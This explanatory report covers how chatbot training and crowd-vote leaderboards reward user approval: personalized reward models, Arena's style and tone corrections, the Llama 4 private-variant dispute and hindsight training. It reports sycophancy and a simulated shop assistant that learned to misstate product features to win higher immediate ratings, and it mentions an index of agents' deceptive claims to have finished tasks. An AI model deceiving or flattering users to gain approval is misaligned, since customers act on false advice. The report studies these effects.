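Personalized chats could mislead a reward model if the training data left out the user's profile. Suppose the woman with the café gives the congratulatory answer a thumbs-up. Without the note about her resignation, people asking about night cafés appear to want congratulations, and training could teach the chatbot to congratulate them even when memory is switched off. Keeping the profile in the data would avoid this, but it would also teach the chatbot more precisely which users to congratulate.

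Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, kept the profile in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of the users' messages, 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what had been wrong. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

The team had a language model summarize each user's past conversations in a persona, for instance someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways:

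- **User-guided rewrites.** The model revises an unsatisfactory answer using the person's follow-up message. DPO training then favours the revision over the original, with the persona in the prompt.
- **User-based rewards.** The model writes 64 answers to a request. An existing reward model scores them with the persona in view, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

Conditioning the reward on the user can change which answer each person usually gets. Suppose a frank and an encouraging answer start out equally likely. Dana's history gives the frank answer a reward 1 point higher, and Eli's history does the same for the encouraging one. A shared reward that averaged the two would leave the answers equally likely. With separate rewards and β at 0.5, the tilting formula gives Dana the frank answer and Eli the encouraging one 88% of the time. This serves both well if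 they differ only in taste, but not if Eli is asking about a plan that would lose money.

To test the results, OpenAI's o3 model read held-out users' histories and compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. These are the shares of comparisons that each version won with a persona in its prompt:

| Version of Llama | Personalization | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
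| Before this training | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Trained with a reward that ignores the user | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Trained on user-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Trained on user-based rewards | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 24.3 points in personalization compares the rewrite-trained model, given a persona, with the original model, given none. When both models have a persona, the gain is 22.7 points. Training with a reward that ignored the user produced a gain of 14.4 points, so taking the user into account added about 8 points, which is still a substantial improvement.

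Ten human judges preferred the two history-trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. Like o3, they judged on behalf of other people. The follow-up messages also did not fully match the training answers, because users had written them in reply to ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had replaced with Llama's. Without filtering, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the user-based evaluation, compared with 23.4 with filtering.

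The main results include no test of sycophancy. If a persona includes a preference for encouragement, an encouraging answer can earn a higher reward in training and a higher personalization score in the evaluation, even when the person needs a warning. Jin and colleagues could test for this by asking the trained models questions where the persona's preference conflicts with the correct answer.

### What users can see and change

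ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI gives users several ways to control it:

| Control | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Shows what ChatGPT may use and accepts corrections | Leaves out some details |
| Sources below an answer | Lists chats, memories or files that contributed | May not show everything that shaped the answer |
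| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to a fact | Does not delete the source |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops its use in future personalization | The fact may remain in the original chat |
| Switching memory off | Stops ordinary personalization from memory | Past chats remain, and limited safety uses continue |

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so removing a fact completely means deleting the chat, the memory and any other copies. The controls also change, and in a forum post, *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a user complains that they can no longer keep saved memories on while turning off references to past chats.

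These controls show users what ChatGPT has stored, but not how it changed an answer. Users can run a rough test of that with temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, before starting one they can choose an unpersonalized version that ignores memory and custom instructions. This version creates no memories, and OpenAI doesn't train on the chat unless the user saves it. The café owner could ask about her plan several times there and several times in ordinary chats, because answers vary even when the question is the same. She could then see whether the warning about wages appears only when ChatGPT lacks the information that she has resigned.

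## Leaderboards built on crowd votes

Arena compares rival companies' models and publishes the ranking, whereas a company running A/B tests compares versions of its own chatbot and usually keeps the results to itself. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

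### From a vote to a score

Suppose the café owner types her question into Arena's battle mode. Two anonymous models answer. She picks the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. She can also call it a tie or reject both. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

Arena fits one score per model to all the votes using the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. It publishes the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings:

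P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(score_A - score_B) / 400))

Under the rating formula, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles. With a 10-point lead, it should win only 51.4%. Models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how the company cleans the votes. Arena limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops users whose votes look arbitrary and conversations in which someone asks a model to identify itself.

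Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the regression that produces the scores, as it had already done for style.

### What voters reward besides correctness

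In August 2024, the research group that then ran the site wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds four features of the answers to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = strength_A - strength_B + c1 × length + c2 × lists + c3 × headings + c4 × bold

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 20 extra words count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable. If long answers win more often than their models' strengths would predict, the length term accounts for the advantage and the models' scores no longer include it.

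| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Response length has the largest effect on votes. If the rescaling used standard deviations, as is usual, a model with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the public scale. Much of the apparent appeal of lists came from length, since the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length.

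The correction changed some models' ranks considerably:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th → 6th | 4th → 3rd |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st → 1st | 1st → 1st |

LMSYS writes that Llama rose substantially, but it gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall. The two small models fell furthest, so presentation probably accounted for much of their earlier rank.

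Style control can also overcorrect. Working through a problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomized trials, in which voters could see longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

Arena later extended the method to emoji count and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone of answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

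With the new terms in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left out the formatting terms. The win rates by tone are less reliable evidence because they don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. If better models also write more cheerful answers, some of the 64% win rate reflects quality.

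### Whether voters prefer agreement

An answer can be long, cheerful or full of emojis without being sycophantic. Arena instructed its tone classifier to ignore the user's messages, so the classifier could not detect whether an answer agreed with them. It could rate a cheerful reply as positive even if the reply told the café owner her plan would lose money, and it would probably rate a flat "Yes, that's right" as neutral even if the user's statement was false.

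To test directly whether voters favor answers that agree with them, Arena could take battles in which the user states a mistaken belief, label which answers agree with it, and add a term for agreement to the regression. Neither of its style analyses includes such a term.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain, people gave higher ratings to more agreeable chatbots, but each participant used only one version. Arena shows voters two answers side by side, which might help a frank answer by exposing what a flattering one left out. However, Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy.

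There is better evidence that votes are a poor measure of factual accuracy. In July 2026, Arena extracted the checkable claims from the answers in about 130,000 text battles and had search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be true. About 87% of the claims were true. Models' accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation with their voter preference scores, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

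OpenAI's models rose or held steady, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily. Arena also found that the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than Grok 4. The Grok 4.1 models had won xAI's live preference test while scoring worse for sycophancy.

Arena's factuality score checks only objective claims. It would detect some sycophancy, such as an answer that repeats a user's false belief about the law, but not an answer that calls a user's café plan brilliant.

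### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, launched a rival ranking in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app in which people talk to a model of their choice. The app sometimes offers to compare that model's next reply with another model's, with both names hidden. The user can decline before seeing either reply. If they accept, the conversation continues from the reply they pick.

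Showdown also uses a Bradley-Terry regression, with terms that correct for length, formatting and loading time. A reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures also reflect other differences between models that write long replies and models that write short ones. With all three corrections, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, mainly because of the length correction. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

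Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something else may explain the pattern. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT users preferred faster responses, which is a reason to treat the earlier finding with caution.

Everyday questions dominated the comparisons. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%. Extended thinking helped Claude on hard prompts, but these were too rare to raise its overall rank. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without extended thinking and 1,067 with it. A company tuning a model for this ranking would have little incentive to improve its reasoning on difficult problems.

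The results also depend on who votes. About 60% of users took part in three comparisons or fewer, so a small group of enthusiasts didn't decide the result. But the median user was 31, and 88.6% had at least started college, so a model that pleases these users may not suit a teenager or a retired person as well.

### How a public ranking reaches training

Developers can use crowd votes most directly by training on them. LMArena, as the company was then called, wrote that it shares a percentage of its data with model providers and publishes some of it for anyone to use. A developer can fit a reward model to these votes just as it would to annotators' choices.

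Style control does not protect against this because it adjusts only the public score, after people have voted. If someone preferred the longer answer, the data still show a win for it. Developers who train on the votes have to make their own correction, as Meta's team did with its annotators' choices.

Scale AI has a stricter policy and doesn't give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, or similar data from the previous 60 days. This makes it harder to tune a model to the current ranking, but a developer could still use older data to learn what such users tend to like.

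Arena has also trained its own reward model on millions of votes. Its AutoEval tool, launched in July 2026, has a new model answer real prompts from the site and uses the reward model's predictions in place of votes to rank it in under an hour. Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April and tested it on models released afterwards. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15 points.

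A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can detect differences that few individual users would notice. Arena recommends it for shortlisting models from a large pool before a full test. If a developer does this with its own checkpoints, the preferences of Arena's voters help determine which ones it keeps, even though no user has seen them. If developers also trained models to score well on AutoEval, it might overestimate them, as Meta's heart predictor did.

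Developers can also test unreleased models on real voters. Arena shows these models under codenames, and LMArena wrote that providers learn from the tests which phrasing sounds more helpful and "what tone feels more human". A company can use the selection route by entering several variants and releasing the one with the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to data let some companies overfit to Arena's ranking.

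The score is worth pursuing because it is public, so a company can advertise a first place, while a win in its own A/B test means little to outsiders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 variant Meta had entered was customized "to optimize for human preference".

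LMArena told its users that their votes had "already changed how models are trained" and which models companies release. It is in a good position to know, but it also benefits commercially if its votes seem influential. It gave no figures that would let readers estimate how much of any chatbot's manner comes from the ranking.

### The case for crowd votes

If a fixed set of test questions leaks into training data, a model can score well by reproducing the answers. Arena's users write new questions every day. LMArena reported that around 70% of prompts each month are new, and argued that developers therefore cannot prepare a model for the test, however many variants they enter.

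This is a strong argument against memorized answers but a much weaker one against learned style. A model can't predict that someone will ask about a night café, but if voters generally prefer long, cheerful answers, it can learn to answer any question that way.

The votes also come from people with an interest in the answer. Arena doesn't pay them, and LMArena says that its users include experts whom labelling companies could not hire. Voters can judge qualities that are hard to score automatically, such as whether a wedding speech is funny. In *Chatbot Arena*, which presents the project, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". But the café owner votes before paying any wages, so the vote can't reflect how well the answer works in practice.

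Critics have objected that Arena helps companies optimize for votes. LMArena replied that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people is good. It also says it evaluates all models the same way, and that it shows new and highly ranked models more often because users want to try them and new models need votes quickly.

Arena defends rewarding style because a chatbot has to communicate well. It worries that good presentation will hide errors, so it now checks facts directly. This distinction is reasonable because clear headings can make a correct answer more useful, and a ranking that removed every effect of style would also undervalue some real improvements.

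### Arena in late 2026

Reuters reported in January 2026 that Arena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts its annualized revenue above $100 million, up from $30 million in January.

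Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs, including labs whose models it ranks. Scale AI has a similar conflict of interest. These conflicts don't show that either company favours its customers in the rankings, but both earn more if developers care about what their users prefer.

Style control now appears to be the default for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, labels the style-controlled table of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena's changelog also suggests this, since Arena made an exception for the web search ranking in August 2025 by returning it to the ordinary formula. The tracker's label doesn't mention emojis or tone, so a cheerful manner may still raise a model's score in the default ranking.

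Factuality is off by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users have to select it from a menu, and it then makes up 25% of the score. Arena chose a moderate weight partly because a model could get a perfect factuality score by making no claims.

In June 2026, Arena also launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the finished files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. One measure, steerability, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, so in September Arena changed the measure to reward getting things right the first time.

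In October, Arena added an Alignment Index for agents. Its *Product Changelog* lists three things the index measures, none of which is sycophancy: unauthorized actions, false attribution, and deceptive claims to have completed a task.

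## Llama 4 and the private testing of leaderboard variants

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for a different version from the one people could download. The dispute that followed produced detailed evidence of how companies use crowd votes to choose between versions, and Arena changed its rules.

### The score of 1417

Meta let anyone download two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick. It said Maverick performed well for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, repeated the claim in a launch post that Willison reproduced. The experimental version ranked second on LMArena, or fifth after correcting for length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

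Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Lambert pointed to the words "experimental chat version", concluded that the Arena version was a different model, and called the results "fake". Arena's users really had preferred that version's answers, but Meta was using their votes to advertise another model.

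On 8 April, Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena rejected Meta's interpretation of its policy and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model. In the battles, the experimental version gave consistently longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emojis. Arena also added the downloadable Maverick to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd.

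The fall from second to 32nd makes the downloadable model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that many models' scores were nearly the same, so losing a few points could drop a model several places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* combines results from many benchmarks and ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time.

Length and formatting probably don't explain most of the gap, because correcting for them lowered the experimental version by only three places. Emojis and tone may explain some of the rest, since the experimental version fell again when Arena later corrected for them.

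### Two answers from Meta's test models

Researchers who questioned Meta's anonymous models on Arena found that the models' styles varied widely. They asked each model who it was, sometimes telling it to give only its name and who had trained it. A model codenamed "kronus" answered, "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, "spider", began one answer with "A refreshingly direct question!" It gave the same two facts, added "That's it. No fluff", and continued for about 100 more words on its name, training data and developers.

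The second answer compliments the user and says it will be brief, but it isn't. It also gives more information, which some voters may have wanted. The evidence doesn't show whether "spider" became the version that scored 1417.

### Explanations from Meta and LeCun

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "a chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena. The Verge noted in its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid this. heise online reported in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Meta had correctly labelled the model "Experimental" on Arena but had not explained that the results did not apply to the downloadable version.

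Al-Dahle said the uneven quality people saw came from services that had not yet set up the new models properly. That may explain some bad answers elsewhere, but it can't explain the difference on Arena, where people were comparing two different models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets, which was a separate accusation because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing their questions.

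In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. The quoted remarks don't mention Arena, but the experimental chat version used there fits what he described. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to launch his own company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports, but Meta's own announcement supports his claim about the use of different models.

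### Twenty-seven private variants

Within weeks of the release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested many more versions on Arena. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclose this interest, and it is a reason to check their claims carefully.

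The paper draws on about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, but its count of private models comes from a much smaller sample. Between January and March 2025, the researchers used a script to collect 5,864 battles and prompt the models for their identities. On the main leaderboard, the answers identified Meta as the developer of 27 anonymous models, Google of ten and Amazon of seven. The image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

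The totals could be too high because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the evidence for two of Meta's 27 models is a single answer each. The totals could also be too low, because 14 private models never named a developer. Arena's published response disputes many of the paper's claims but not the figure of 27. The abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, keeps the figure but attributes it to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

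The researchers suspect that Google and OpenAI had also been testing several versions at once. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another version a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, but Google may have finished two versions at about the same time.

### Lucky variants and tuned variants

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain in two ways. The winner may have had lucky votes, which raise its score without changing how the chatbot behaves. Or people may prefer its answers, which the company can change by tuning a variant for voters.

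The paper's appendix gives a way to separate the two. After 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If the variants' true scores also differ, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

expected lead = E × √(spread² + noise²)

Here E is the expected best of the draws, in standard deviations, spread is the standard deviation of the true scores, and noise is 6.3. For 27 variants, E is 2.00. The share of the lead due to luck is noise² / (spread² + noise²), which gives these results:

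| Spread of true scores | Winner's expected lead | Due to luck | Remains with fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical variants) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 points | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 points | 42 | 4 | 38 |

If the variants differ even moderately, most of the winner's lead reflects what voters like. No one outside Meta and Arena knows how much Meta's variants actually differ.

In the main simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily, so its results were unrelated to the real site. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but a company would still gain from picking its best variant.

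LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. An exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides hardly disagree about how many points luck can add.

The appendix also contains an answer to the claim that the gain shrinks to zero. Unlimited votes would remove only the luck, and a variant that people really prefer would keep its lead. LMArena accepts this and considers it a benefit, writing that any substantial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". But if voters like emojis and compliments, a variant with more of both counts as improved, whether or not its answers are more useful.

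The researchers also tested Arena by submitting the same Cohere image model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still benefit from the noise.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. If the reported ranges are 95% intervals, the true difference is probably between about 4 and 72 points. This suggests that candidates from the same company can differ in their appeal to voters, but one pair is too little evidence to estimate how much they usually differ.

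### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own models can collect the prompts from their battles. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

Some models also appear far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. The daily samples were small. OpenAI's figure comes from 100 battles on the day after GPT-4.5 was released, when many users would have wanted to try it. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often regardless of who made them.

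The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models account for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the researchers count models with downloadable weights but more restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%. Adding their two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To find out how much the Arena data might help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

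| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge stayed about the same. The researchers describe this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on Arena itself.

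The researchers note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. This makes the test a reasonable guide to how ordinary models compare, but it may overestimate models trained on similar prompts, as Meta's heart predictor overestimated models trained to score well on it.

Flat MMLU scores don't prove the gain was superficial, since multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model has learned to write a better email. The experiment shows that a model can learn from Arena data what scores well on this kind of test. The researchers didn't measure whether the model also became more flattering or agreed with users' mistakes more often.

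Of the prompts the researchers collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. These repeats give developers with recent data a small advantage in addition to what they can learn about style.

### Whether the policy was secret

The researchers said Arena had an "unstated policy" that let a few favoured companies test many variants. LMArena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. That policy (LMSYS, 2024) said the public ranking would include only models available to outsiders. But in its response to the paper, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants. LMArena had therefore disclosed that it tested models privately, but apparently had not made clear that developers could test many versions at once.

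LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that large labs submit more models because they build more, and that any developer could submit as many as the site had room for, although this doesn't help developers who don't know about it. It cited the nine unreleased Cohere models it had tested since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, some of Cohere's tests were part of the researchers' own study, and the researchers say the company had never tested privately before.

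Arena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest test score. Willison was disappointed that this didn't address the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score, and leave the others' scores unpublished. Publishing the scores of all 27 Meta variants would have shown how much they differed and helped settle the argument over the simulation.

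### Rule changes and the effect on users

Arena has changed several rules since the two disputes. In its response to the paper, it said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This should remove most of the benefit of luck, because the winning variant is scored again, but a variant that voters really prefer will keep its lead.

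LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, openly allows all developers to test multiple variants, subject to the site's capacity. The researchers had wanted a strict limit, such as three at a time, and every score published permanently. The policy also introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. The researchers had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

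The rule most relevant to Llama 4, in Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks of the score's release and give Arena access to it for at least 30 days.

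Meta's case is stronger evidence that companies have an incentive to tune models for voters than that this tuning affected users. Meta got publicity from the variant that voters liked, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Meta also invited people to try Llama 4 in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but in its replies to the controversy it didn't make clear which version those apps used.

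The researchers' list of private models includes an OpenAI model they found on Arena in early 2025. Its codename, "gpt4o-lmsys-0315a-ev3-text", suggests a version of GPT-4o from 15 March. Later that month, OpenAI released the GPT-4o version it returned to after withdrawing its sycophantic April update. The dates suggest a possible link between the private model and this widely used product, but they don't show that the two models were the same or that Arena's votes influenced the release.

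Arena's requirement that the ranked model be identical to the released one makes the ranking less misleading, but it may also give voters' preferences more influence over the models people use. In 2025, Meta could advertise a variant tuned for votes and offer a different one for download. Under the new rule, a company that wants the high score has to release the tuned model.

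## Using long-term wellbeing in place of short-term approval

People rate a chatbot's answer before they know how well its advice will work. A wellbeing signal comes later, after the conversation or over weeks and months, and measures whether using the chatbot has left someone better off. A company could gather this evidence in several ways, each suited to a different stage of development.

| Alternative | What it assesses | Where it could enter | Main difficulty |
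|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight rating | An answer, once the user knows the outcome | Reward-model data | Outcomes arrive late |
| Delayed survey | The user's life weeks or months later | A/B tests and long holdouts | Few people reply, and each reply covers many conversations |
| Whole-conversation reward | The full exchange | Reinforcement learning | One score has to cover every reply |
| Expert rubric | An answer, against written criteria | Fine-tuning examples, rewards, offline tests | It grades the answer, not the effect on the person |
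| Reliance limit | How often answers encourage unhealthy dependence | The decision to release a checkpoint | The company has to be willing to delay a launch |

The café owner could give a hindsight rating in spring, when she knows whether the advice about her licence was right. In a delayed survey, she would report how she is doing in general, which depends on much more than the chatbot. A whole-conversation reward could penalize the chatbot for needlessly spreading a recipe over ten messages, even if each message was fine by itself.

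### Training on hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to train on hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. They start from the idea that people who rate advice immediately are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the chatbot's words influence that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by raising people's hopes.

They tested the idea in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three options or nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The researchers score the result for the customer, which they call true utility, as follows:

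- Buying a product without the feature scores -1.
- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it lies, the customer expects a score of up to 1 and gets -1. Customers will tend to rate the lie higher than the truth if asked immediately, but not if asked after delivery.

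The training method has five steps:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated customer, in two different versions of the conversation.
2. After each version, the customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. Another language model, the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the right resolution.
4. The customer learns the outcome and picks the better of the two conversations.
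5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to talk as it did in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary training on feedback leaves out the third step. Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model, played the customer and served as the world model. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained smaller Llama models, using either DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. These are the results of reinforcement learning for Llama 2 7B, with both measures on a scale from -1 to 1:

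| Feedback used in training | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the 70B model simulating outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the 7B model simulating outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot had almost perfect ratings, but its customers would have done better to buy nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of -0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. With hindsight training, the average was 0.18, which is positive but still far from the maximum. The same pattern appeared in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

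Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with help from a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, this time based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
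| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on immediate ratings would have found no real difference between these chatbots. The result suggests that a company might lose little approval by training on hindsight, at least when people can't check the advice. However, the participants were shopping to meet requirements set by the researchers, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

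### How far hindsight training could extend

The simulated outcomes help because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model is inaccurate. But an inaccurate world model can still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that most night cafés thrive, the chatbot will learn to recommend opening one. In the shop, the outcome came from a product list, but a simulation of how a month of companionship affects someone's friendships would be largely guesswork.

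Hindsight can also favour excessive caution. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, bad advice to open a café is easier to detect than bad advice not to open one. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the simulated customer full information about the outcome, but nobody has such information about a café that never opened.

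A company that waits for real outcomes has to decide how long to wait. The paper includes a proof that limits what a short wait can miss. If each month counts for a fraction γ as much as the month before, then after n months

largest share missed = γⁿ

With γ at 0.9, waiting one month could miss up to 90% of the largest possible difference between two versions of a chatbot, waiting six months up to 53%, and waiting two years up to 8%. These are worst cases. Many outcomes become clear much sooner, but others would arrive only after the company had replaced the model.

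The effects of training on hindsight in the shop also carried over to other tasks, but the effect on sycophancy was small. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original Llama 3 8B scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 70.0%, and the version trained on hindsight scored 66.7%.

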